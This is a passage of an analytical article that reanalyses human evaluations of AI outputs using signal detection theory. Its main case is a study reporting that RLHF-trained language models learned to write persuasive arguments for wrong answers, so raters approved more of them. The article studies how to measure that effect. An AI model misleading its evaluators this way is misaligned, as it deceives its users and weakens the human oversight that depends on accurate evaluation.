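# Did raters lose discrimination or become more lenient? A signal detection reanalysis of studies in which AI outputs misled their evaluators

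## Two ways a rater can come to approve more wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, to produce outputs that people rate highly. Older reinforcement learning needed an engineer to write a rule for what counts as success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF as replacing that rule with a learned model of people's preferences. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the procedure into two main parts. First, people pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and a "reward model" learns from many such picks to score any answer. (The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores.) Second, training the language model against these scores makes the answers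 people would prefer more probable and the others less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLHF the tool most associated with recent progress in post-training, which is all the training after a language model's first long pass over web text.

In this loop, the raters' opinion of an answer stands in for its correctness, and no one has to check whether the raters are right. A wrong answer that they like gets as much reward as a right one, so the model learns to produce more like it. A developer who then asks similar raters to check the finished model will count those answers as successes.

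Researchers have started counting how often people approve wrong outputs, and Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that people did so more often after RLHF. Raters may approve more wrong answers because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they now approve more answers of both kinds. We can't tell which happened from the count of wrong approvals alone.

### Sensitivity and criterion

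Psychologists have had a standard way of handling this problem, signal detection theory, since the early 1950s. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates the problem with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes, I saw that one" every time. The person scores 100% but may have a superb memory or none at all. To find out which, the test must also include faces the person did not study. Likewise, a rater who approves every correct AI answer has not shown any ability to tell right from wrong answers if they also approve every wrong one.

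The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The "signal" here is correctness, but some authors use the opposite convention. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) frame human oversight of AI as a signal detection problem in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* and treat the error as the signal, so their hit is a caught mistake. Switching conventions leaves the measure of discrimination unchanged but flips the sign of the measure of bias, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

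Signal detection theory represents a rater's impression of each output as a single number, its apparent quality. Correct outputs look better than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct answers look clumsy and some wrong ones look excellent. In the simplest version, the equal-variance model, apparent quality follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, though real judgements may well violate this assumption. The rater approves every output whose apparent quality exceeds a threshold. H is the proportion of correct outputs above the threshold, and F is the proportion of wrong outputs above it.

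Two measures follow. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into a standard normal score, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common width. If d′ is zero, raters cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. At c = 0, a rater is as likely to reject a correct output as to approve a wrong one. A rater with a negative c is lenient, and one with a positive c is strict.

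Accuracy alone does not distinguish a loss of discrimination from greater leniency. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which language models judge whether a request calls for an outside tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models told the two kinds of request apart about equally well but needed opposite corrections.

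### One rise in false alarms, three verdicts

In an invented example, raters approve 70% of a model's correct answers (H) and 30% of its wrong ones (F) before training. Since z(70%) = 0.52 and z(30%) = −0.52, d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. After training, F rises to 50%. Whether the raters lost discrimination, became more lenient, or both depends on the new value of H.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, if half the answers are correct |
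|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| After, if H rises | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% |
| After, if H falls | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After, if H stays put | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% |

If H rises to 85%, sensitivity does not change (the gap between 1.05 and 1.04 is rounding; an H of 85.3% would close it). This is a pure leniency shift, in which raters separate right from wrong as well as before, but c falls and they approve more correct and wrong answers alike. If H falls to 50%, raters approve half of all answers, right or wrong. Sensitivity drops to zero, and the criterion does not change. If H stays at 70%, sensitivity halves and the criterion becomes more lenient.

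A paper that reported only the rise from 30% to 50% would be compatible with every row. Also reporting accuracy would not help much, because accuracy falls in every row, including the one where the raters lost no ability to discriminate. Telling the rows apart requires both rates, and where a paper gives only one, the other has to be calculated from whatever totals it reports.

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves while sensitivity stays fixed. The starting point (30%, 70%) and the H = 85% row (50%, 85%) lie on the same curve. The other two "after" rows lie on lower curves.

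Which row is true can matter a great deal for RLHF, because the training data often consist of comparisons, and a comparison has no threshold. The rater picks whichever answer looks better. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, which shares its title with Wixted's entry, shows that the chance of picking correctly in such a pair equals the area under the ROC curve. Under the equal-variance model, this is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Before training, the raters in the example pick the correct answer over the wrong one 77% of the time. A pure leniency shift leaves that figure at 77%. If H stays at 70%, the figure drops to 64%, and with H at 50% it drops to 50%, which is chance. Leniency therefore does little harm to a reward model that learns from pairs of equally polished answers, but it does harm people who look over a single answer and decide whether to use it.

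Leniency is sometimes justified, because a rater who notices that the model has improved has good reason to approve more of its outputs. Landy derives the threshold that an ideal observer would choose, which depends on d′, how common the signal is, and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose both errors are equally bad and let p be the share of a model's outputs that are correct. The best criterion is then c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, which is zero at p = 50%. If training raises p to 70% while d′ stays at 1.05, the best criterion is −0.81. A rater who adopted it would approve 91% of correct answers and 61% of wrong ones. F would be double its value at c = 0, but the rater would judge 75% of outputs correctly, against 70% for a rater who kept c at zero. Landy reports that people in such situations typically move their threshold in the right direction, but not as far as an ideal observer would.

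### A lenient measure without a lenient rater

If c falls in a study while d′ holds steady, the obvious conclusion is that the raters relaxed their standard. People do sometimes shift their standard this way. In the brain-imaging study *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants looked for targets under two sets of instructions. Average c was −0.13 when the instructions stressed finding targets and 0.73 when they stressed avoiding false alarms, while d′ was similar in both conditions.

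The reverse inference does not hold. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) illustrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers for 1,000 trials each. On every trial the observer saw a line of either 5 or 7 cm and called it "long" if it looked longer than 6 cm. Perceived length varied at random around its average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. The tails moved that average up or down by 13%, which the paper's diagrams draw as a shift of about 0.8 cm for both lines. Nothing else changed, including the 6 cm cutoff for calling a line "long".

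With an equal shift of 0.8 cm and the tails pointing out, such an observer should answer "long" for 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones. With the tails pointing in, the rates should be 57% and 7%. Sensitivity is 1.67 in both cases, but the criterion is −0.67 with the tails out and +0.67 with the tails in. Anyone who saw only these figures would probably conclude that the observer had become much more willing to answer "long", when in fact the lines looked longer.

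Witt and colleagues then ran the simulation again with undistorted perception and a threshold that moved, and got similar values of d′ and c. (Their paper defines c as z(H) + z(F), which flips its sign and doubles its size, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The values were similar because c measures the threshold's position relative to the two curves, so shifting both curves to the right has the same effect on c as shifting the threshold to the left.

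Human data look similar, which matters because simulated observers do whatever their programmers specify. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* tested people on the Müller-Lyer figure itself and found that longer arrowheads, which strengthen the illusion, moved the measured decision bias further from zero. Witt and colleagues also discuss an illusion in which two beeps make a single flash look like two. Other methods have produced convincing evidence that people really see the second flash. Yet when Witt and colleagues used published accuracy scores to compare one-beep and two-beep trials, d′ was about the same (0.83 and 0.73) and the large difference was in c.

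The same ambiguity has caused a dispute in research on how people judge arguments, a task closer to evaluating essays and computer programs than judging lines and flashes is. In experiments on belief bias, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and they accept more arguments, both valid and invalid, when they find the conclusions believable. Some researchers interpreted this as a change of criterion. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, objected that two explanations fit the data equally well. People may demand less of believable arguments, or believable arguments may seem stronger to them. The data favor the first explanation only if one assumes beforehand that believability doesn't make invalid arguments seem stronger. In their reply, *Alleviating the concerns with the SDT approach to reasoning*, Trippas,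 Verde and Handley (2015) accepted that if believability made valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount, the effect would be indistinguishable from response bias. But they called this a specific circumstance and maintained that the model still serves its main purpose, which is to distinguish changes in accuracy from changes that might be bias alone.

RLHF can make a model's prose more fluent, better organised and more confident whether or not the content is right. If correct and wrong answers gain equally in apparent quality, raters with a fixed standard will approve more of both, so d′ will stay the same and c will fall. In the table's H = 85% row, a gain of 0.52 units in every answer's apparent quality is enough to produce the shift. A "leniency shift" therefore describes where the threshold sits relative to these outputs, which doesn't establish whether any rater became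 more lenient.

An experimenter could partly answer that further question by mixing outputs from the old model with outputs from the new one. Raters would approve more of the old outputs if they had become more lenient in general, but not if they were responding to better-looking text. They might, however, hold the two models to different standards. Singmann and Kellen doubt that people change their criterion from one trial to the next, but Trippas and colleagues answer that people seem able to when the items are visibly different in kind. Trained models often have a recognisable style, so mixing the outputs would make separate standards less likely without ruling them out.

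Another option is to reverse the question. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped patch pointed up or down relative to an imaginary mark on its right, and on other trials relative to a mark on its left. Changing sides reverses which key goes with which tilt, so a person who sees the patch as tilted will switch keys, while a person who just likes pressing "up" will not. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a bias in how they chose. Dong and colleagues did something similar with language models, adding questions for which "No" meant "go ahead", and found that four of the 16 models they tested looked reluctant to act mainly because of a bias toward the word "No". Human raters could be tested in a similar way by asking some of them whether an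 answer is correct and others whether it contains a mistake. That would expose a habit of saying yes but not a lower standard of correctness, because a rater with a lower standard would report fewer mistakes, just as if the text had improved.

So far, right and wrong answers have become more convincing by the same amount. If only the wrong answers do, which is the outcome that worries people most about RLHF, both d′ and c fall. The wrong curve moves towards the correct one, so d′ shrinks by the full distance it moves. The midpoint between the curves moves half as far, so c falls by half that distance. In the row where H stays at 70%, wrong answers gain 0.52 units, so d′ drops by 0.52 and c by 0.26, although the raters have done nothing different. Witt and colleagues suggest that c reflects decisions alone when a manipulation shifts only one of the two curves, but that cannot be right when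 c is measured from the midpoint. Landy's chapter instead measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve, which stays fixed when only the signal curve moves. Here the wrong answers are the noise, so Landy's criterion would fall by the full 0.52. The unchanged hit rate is a better clue that the raters' threshold has stayed the same, but it isn't conclusive, since a lower threshold could cancel out a drop in how good the correct answers look.

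Sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because d′ depends on the answers as well as the raters. Landy traces the randomness in the evidence to both the outside world and the observer, and the distance between the curves depends on both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are as well as how capable the overseer is. In the row where d′ falls to zero, the raters may have stopped reading and started guessing, or they may have read every answer as carefully as before, but the wrong answers had become as persuasive as the right ones. In the second case, their d′ should return to 1.05 if they rate the old model's answers again.

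## What can be calculated from published rates

Papers on how people judge AI outputs rarely report d′ or c. They report percentages, but often not both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are needed to calculate d′ and c. Simple algebra can sometimes recover the missing rate from the published figures. The resulting d′ still has a margin of error and depends on assumptions, and either can be enough to change the conclusion.

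### Why F alone never settles it

Under the equal-variance model, the definitions of d′ and c combine into a single equation:

z(F) = −(c + d′/2)

So F determines the sum c + d′/2, but not c or d′ separately. In the earlier example, where F rose from 30% to 50%, the sum fell by 0.52, which could mean that the raters became more lenient, lost discrimination or both. Discrimination may even have improved. If H rose from 70% to 95%, then d′ rose from 1.05 to 1.64, and F still rose because c fell to −0.82. Recruiting more raters would make the estimate of F more precise but would not show which of these changes occurred.

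The share of flaws that people catch has the same problem, because it equals 1 − F if people reject an output whenever they think they have found a flaw.

### Recovering the missing rates

A paper that omits H may still report three totals: the approval rate a (the share of all outputs that raters approve), the evaluation error rate e (the share they judge wrongly, in either direction) and the correctness p (the share that are in fact correct, according to an answer key or something similar). Approvals consist of correct outputs that raters approve and wrong outputs that they approve. Errors consist of correct outputs that they reject and wrong outputs that they approve. In symbols:

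a = pH + (1 − p)F

e = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F and leaves a − e = 2pH − p. Adding the lines removes H and leaves a + e = p + 2(1 − p)F. Rearranging gives both rates:

H = (a − e + p) / (2p)

F = (a + e − p) / (2(1 − p))

For example, if 40% of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 55% of all its answers and misjudge 35%, then H is 75% and F is 42%. That makes d′ about 0.89 and c about −0.23.

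The formulas apply only if the three totals describe the same outputs and every judgement is either an approval or a rejection. The error rate e can never be smaller than the gap between the approval rate a and the proportion correct p. For example, raters who approve 60% of outputs when only 45% are correct must be wrong about at least 15% of them. If a paper's totals break this rule, they probably come from different sets of outputs, and the formulas don't apply.

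Some papers give only the change from one model to another. If both models have the same p, the changes in the two rates are:

ΔH = (Δa − Δe) / (2p)

ΔF = (Δa + Δe) / (2(1 − p))

Reported changes in the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) show whether each rate rose or fell, but d′ also depends on where the rates started. If both rates rise by 10 points from H = 70% and F = 30%, d′ barely changes, from 1.05 to 1.10. If they rise by 10 points from H = 85% and F = 50%, d′ increases from 1.04 to 1.39.

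The condition about p needs care because training is supposed to change p. Suppose raters keep H at 70% and F at 30% while the model improves from 50% to 60% correct. Approval rises from 50% to 54%, and the error rate stays at 30%. An analyst who assumed p was still 50% would calculate H = 74% and F = 34%, and would report a small leniency shift even though the raters had not changed.

Rounding can matter too. If rounding changes a by half a point, H changes by half a point when p is 50% and by 1.25 points when p is 20%. Rounding in e can add as much again. This makes H imprecise for a model that is rarely right and F imprecise for one that is rarely wrong.

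The formulas simplify when half the outputs are correct:

H − F = 1 − 2e

*Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity* (Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues, 2018) gives the same relation in terms of the proportion correct, which equals ½(H − F) + ½. If raters misjudge exactly half of such a set, H equals F and d′ is zero however strict or lenient they are, so we don't need to know a. If they misjudge slightly less than half, d′ depends on a. At e = 45%, H exceeds F by 10 points, so d′ is 0.25 if raters approve half of the outputs and 0.36 if they approve 20% or 80%. Only raters who approve nearly everything or nearly nothing could have a large d′ at that error rate.

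This shortcut fails when the split is uneven. Suppose 70% of outputs are correct, raters approve only 30%, and they misjudge 50%. H is then 36% and F is 17%, so d′ is about 0.6, which means the raters can discriminate to some extent even though they are right only half the time. Someone who approved every output in the same set would misjudge only 30% but show no ability to discriminate.

### How precise is a recovered d′?

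H and F come from limited numbers of judgements, so d′ is only an estimate. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, discusses the usual approximation for its variance, which comes from Gourevitch and Galanter. With n judgements of correct outputs and m judgements of wrong ones, it is:

Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H) / (n φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m φ(z(F))²)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The term H(1 − H)/n is the sampling variance of a proportion, and dividing by φ² converts it to the z scale.

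With 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, each judged once, and rates near one half, each of the two terms in the variance of d′ is 0.25/(100 × 0.159), or 0.0157, where 0.159 is the square of φ(0) = 0.399. The terms sum to 0.0314, so the standard error is about 0.18. A before-and-after comparison has two such estimates, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 and the 95% margin is roughly plus or minus 0.5. In the earlier example, d′ fell from 1.05 to 0.52, a drop that a study of this size could only just distinguish from chance. Cutting the standard error of the difference to 0.1 would take about 630 judgements of each kind for each model. The standard error of c is half that of d′.

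A study with 100 outputs of each kind could easily miss a drop of 0.3 in d′, so a finding of "no significant change in d′" does not show that discrimination stayed the same.

Miller calculated the exact distribution of d′ and found that the standard formula gives quite accurate confidence intervals with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition. But the formula assumes that judgements are independent and that all raters are alike. Botella and Suero (2019), in *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics*, examined 20 groups or conditions from seven articles on memory and attention and found the assumption that participants were alike untenable in most of the studies.

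Ignoring differences between raters makes the margin too narrow. Suppose 20 raters judge five correct outputs each, with an average hit rate of 50%. If the raters are all alike, the standard error of H is 5 points. If their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 6.4 points. The margin is also too narrow when many raters judge the same few outputs, because one unusually persuasive wrong answer can fool all of them at once. A study that shows the same questions to the same raters before and after may be more precise, since part of this variation cancels out of the difference, but we can't tell how much from published percentages. Unless a study has that kind of matching, the formula's margin is best read as optimistic.

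### The unequal-variance trap

A larger study makes the estimate of d′ more precise, but it doesn't correct the error if the model behind d′ is wrong. The equal-variance model requires apparent quality to vary as much among correct outputs as among wrong ones. Suppose instead that apparent quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among wrong outputs, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 among correct ones. The raters and outputs stay the same, and only the approval threshold moves.

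| Threshold | H | F | Computed d′ | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| −1 | 91% | 84% | 0.33 | −1.17 |
| −2 | 98% | 98% | 0 | −2.00 |

In this example, the raters' discrimination stays the same when the threshold moves from 1 to 0, but the computed d′ falls from 1.0 to 0.67, as if they had lost a third of it. For a threshold t, z(H) is (1 − t)/1.5 and z(F) is −t, so the computed d′ is (2 + t)/3. It falls by a third of a unit each time the threshold drops by one.

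If wrong outputs vary more than correct ones, the error is in the opposite direction. With the two standard deviations swapped, the same criterion shift from 1 to 0 raises the computed d′ from 0.67 to 1.0. Greater variation among wrong outputs is plausible for AI, since wrong answers range from gibberish to a proof with a single sign error. Without knowing which group varies more, we can't say whether a leniency shift would lower or raise the computed d′.

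To measure how often this produces false findings, Rotello, Masson and Verde simulated experiments in which two conditions differed only in response bias (*Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, 2008). A single-point measure is calculated from one pair of H and F. A valid measure should have shown a significant difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time. According to Rhodes and colleagues, measures that did not match the process generating the data typically showed one more than 20% of the time. These errors were rarest when the measure suited the data.

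Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, repeated the exercise with d′, H − F and A′, another common measure. The false discovery rates rose to 100% with large samples and many trials, because more data shrinks the standard error without removing the bias. The false loss of 0.33 in the table's first step is little more than one standard error with 100 judgements of each kind before and after, and nearly four with 1,000 of each.

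The more unequal the spreads are, the more a change in threshold alters the computed d′. Levi and colleagues report that in tests of recognition memory, the apparent familiarity of studied items typically has a standard deviation 25% larger than that of new items. With that ratio, moving the threshold by one unit changes the computed d′ by 0.2, somewhat less than in the table. Levi and colleagues recommend replacing d′ with a measure called da, which divides the distance between the two centres by an average (the root mean square) of the two standard deviations. In the table, da is 0.78 in every row. But calculating da requires the ratio of the spreads, which usually comes from confidence ratings and can't be calculated from one H and one F.

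Lowering a threshold lets through more correct and more incorrect outputs, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. If F rises while H falls, a threshold shift therefore cannot be the whole explanation, even if the variances are unequal, though sampling error could still produce the pattern. When p is unchanged, F has risen and H has fallen whenever the published error rate rises by more than the approval rate moves in either direction. For example, if half the outputs are correct, approval rises by 5 points and the error rate rises by 10, then H has fallen by 5 points and F has risen by 15.

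When both rates rise, a pure threshold shift can always explain the change if apparent quality varies more among correct outputs than among wrong ones by the right ratio, so the test is whether that ratio is plausible. Suppose H goes from 70% to 75% while F goes from 30% to 50%. For both points to lie on the same ROC curve, apparent quality would have to vary about 3.5 times as much among correct outputs as among wrong ones. That seems implausible, so a loss of discrimination is the more likely explanation. A required ratio of 1.2 would be much harder to dismiss, and the rates would then not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

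### Pooled raters, perfect scores and "unsure"

Published rates usually combine many raters, and combining them can lower d′ by itself. For example, two raters could each have a d′ of 2, with the strict one approving 50% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones, and the lenient one approving 98% and 50%. Together they approve 74% and 26%, for a pooled d′ of 1.28. If raters' thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, pooling divides d′ by √(1 + τ²), a loss of about 11% when τ is 0.5. So if a new model's style makes some raters stricter and others more lenient, their pooled d′ will fall even though none of them has become worse at telling right from wrong.

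The alternative is to calculate d′ for each rater and average the results. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*, compared the two methods to find when each is less biased. Averaging requires individual data, which published totals don't include. Perfect scores are also a bigger problem when averaging, because a rater who rejects every wrong output has an F of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity.

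Two corrections are common for rates of 0 or 1. One replaces a count of 0 with 0.5 and a count of N with N − 0.5. The other, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total. With either correction, the result depends on the number of trials. Under the log-linear correction, a rater who rejects all 20 wrong outputs gets z(F) = −1.98, while one who rejects all 100 gets −2.58.

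When a rater has few trials, d′ can depend more on how rates of 0 and 1 are corrected than on the data. For a rater with eight trials of each kind, Miller found that the highest possible d′ was 3.1 if 0.5 replaced a count of zero, 8.4 if 0.0001 did, and 2.3 if the experimenter threw out perfect scores. Unequal numbers of trials can also produce a difference where none exists. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments comparing people who had 20 trials of each kind with people who had 80, all with the same true d′ of 2.56. The group with fewer trials came out significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. This could affect a comparison between AI models if one of them makes far fewer mistakes and so gives raters fewer wrong outputs to judge. Pooling mostly avoids the problem, because pooled rates are seldom exactly 0 or 1, but it introduces its own bias.

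The analyst also has to decide how to count "unsure" answers. Suppose raters mark 60% of correct outputs as right, 20% as unsure and 20% as wrong, and for wrong outputs the figures are 30%, 20% and 50%.

| Treatment of "unsure" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Approval | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Left out | 75% | 37.5% | 0.99 | −0.18 |

How "unsure" answers are coded greatly affects c, because counting them as approval amounts to lowering the threshold for approval. Excluding them raises d′, because it removes the outputs that raters found hardest to judge. If "unsure" answers become more common after training, excluding them may hide a loss of discrimination.

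An "unsure" category can, however, be useful to an analyst who has all three shares. The first two rows are two points on the same ROC curve, and the slope between them in z units estimates the ratio of the wrong outputs' spread to the correct outputs' spread. Here the slope is 1.12, fairly close to the ratio of 1 that the equal-variance model assumes.

### A precedent from research on fake news

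Psychologists have already done this kind of reanalysis on a well-known set of experiments, and the result is still disputed. The experiments tested two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!, which are meant to "inoculate" players against misinformation by having them spread it. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, players produce fake news and gather followers using six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! takes about five minutes and deals with COVID-19. Participants rated true and fake news items on seven-point scales of reliability or manipulativeness before and after playing. Most of the studies found that players believed fake news less afterwards. One paper left the ratings of true news out of its main analysis, and another did not report them at all, which amounts to publishing F without H.

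Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, obtained the individual ratings from five published papers. They cut the seven-point scale at each point in turn, so that "4 or higher" was one possible definition of "true", "5 or higher" was another, and so on. Each cut gave a hit rate (the share of true items above it) and a false-alarm rate (the share of fake items above it), and together the cuts traced an ROC curve. For each participant they calculated the area under this curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination and does not require equal variances. For bias they used an index called B″D:

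B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The measure of response bias runs from −1 (lenient) to 1 (strict), and the researchers averaged it over the cutoffs. Four of the experiments compared players with a control group in this way. Each "after" figure is the average of all the later tests.

| Game | Players / controls | Players' AUC | Controls' AUC | Players' B″D | Controls' B″D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
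| Bad News | 96 / 102 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News | 58 / 60 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Bad News | 54 / 56 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| Go Viral! | 151 / 235 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

The players became much stricter and hardly any better at telling true news from fake. None of the three Bad News groups in the table improved significantly in AUC. The Go Viral! players did, but only a week after the game, in a test with different headlines, and the control group, who had played Tetris, improved in that test too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly led people to call all news false more often. They added that a change in measured bias need not mean that anyone's threshold moved, since the news items may have come to seem less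 true.

Two other results looked better for Bad News. In an online survey of 13,564 players, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and in a later experiment with 1,002 people in India the improvement was larger. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham question both results in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. In the survey, the researchers had invented the fake headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players already gave the true headlines close to the highest possible ratings, which left little room to detect the game's effect on those ratings. In the Indian experiment, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier.

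Seabrooke and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 150 Indian participants, using the same headlines but swapping the two sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. The sample was large enough to detect an improvement as large as the one in the earlier Indian experiment, but not a very small one. They also list a study of 882 people in which discrimination improved a little and players became slightly less strict.

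The games' proponents answered with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making participants generally more sceptical.

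The two sides' estimates of discrimination differ less than their conclusions do. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's summary, AUC rose by between 0.01 and 0.03 in seven of the eight groups of players and stayed level in the eighth, while it rose in some of the five control groups and fell in others. An increase from 0.75 to 0.78 corresponds to a rise in d′ of about 0.14. Most of these experiments were too small to detect a rise of that size, but a pool of 37,025 people might well be large enough. Sample size can't explain the disagreement about bias, because the shift was plain even in groups of fewer than 60 players. The pool's inclusion of videos might partly explain it.

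Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found the reply impressive and moved back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still worries that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' research group. If the group tends to write fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to identify, people could learn to spot those without getting better at spotting real misinformation. More experiments of the same kind would not expose this flaw. He also points to an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues, who found more scepticism but no better discrimination.

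## Reading-comprehension answers before and after training on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved many more wrong outputs after the training, and the researchers conclude that RLHF "weakens humans' ability to evaluate". This is a claim about discrimination, but their evidence is a higher evaluation error rate, which a shift towards leniency can also produce. The paper gives no hit rate for either task, but its other figures allow a rough estimate for the reading questions.

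### How the experiment worked

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or about 3,800 words. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. Of the four options for each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to pick one of these two and write an argument for it.

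The initial model was Llama-2-7B, a small open model that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. They trained it further in two separate runs. One run used a "task-specific" reward model, trained on people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about questions of this kind. The other used a "general" reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and say which is better.

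The researchers hired 45 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to judge the outputs. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After each had practised on ten arguments, the researchers dropped raters with very low accuracy, especially any who blindly agreed with the model, and kept 35. The remaining raters were probably stricter and more discerning than people a company might hire without this screening, so the levels of d′ and c may not carry over to other raters. The screening matters less for the change between models, because the same people judged both.

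On each trial, raters saw the passage, the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. They had three minutes, far too little time for most people to read the whole passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They could choose A or B with 100% or 75% confidence, or say they were not sure. Wen and colleagues converted each response into a level of confidence in the model's answer and counted anything above 50% as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

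Raters chose between A and B. A rater who ignored the argument and relied only on the passage would find the correct option equally often whichever side the model took, so H would equal 1 − F and c would be zero. A negative c means the arguments made raters more likely to pick the model's choice, and a positive c means the arguments made them less likely to pick it or left them unsure.

Each comparison used 250 questions. The initial and trained models were both right or both wrong on 200 of them, with the two cases balanced, and only one model was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the responses to estimate approval, correctness and error for questions in general, but they calculated F without reweighting, using only questions that both models got wrong. Each question had two options, so on these questions both models chose the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed.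 Comparing F before and after training is therefore a good way to test whether the arguments became more persuasive. But F covers a different set of questions from the other totals, which complicates the recovery of H.

### Recovering the hit rates

Wen and colleagues report these figures:

| | Task-specific reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (F) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
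| Evaluation error rate (e) | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Change in approval rate (a) | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |

(The paper's formulas for F and e name the training reward where they should name the human verdict. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying definitions describe human judgements.)

H also depends on correctness, p. Under the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to a diagram in Wen and colleagues' paper. A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports about 52% before training and 50% after. The calculations below use these values for both rewards. This is a fairly safe assumption for the task-specific reward, since Wen and colleagues' paper describes correctness as barely changing.

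One way to estimate H is to assume that the reported F applies to all wrong answers. Before task-specific training, 48% of answers were wrong and raters approved 41.0% of those, so wrongly approved answers made up 19.7% of the total. Raters erred on 42.9% of all answers, so the other 23.2 percentage points must be correct answers they rejected. Since 52% of answers were correct, raters rejected 44.7% of the correct answers, and H was 55.3%. The same calculation gives an H of 48.1% after training.

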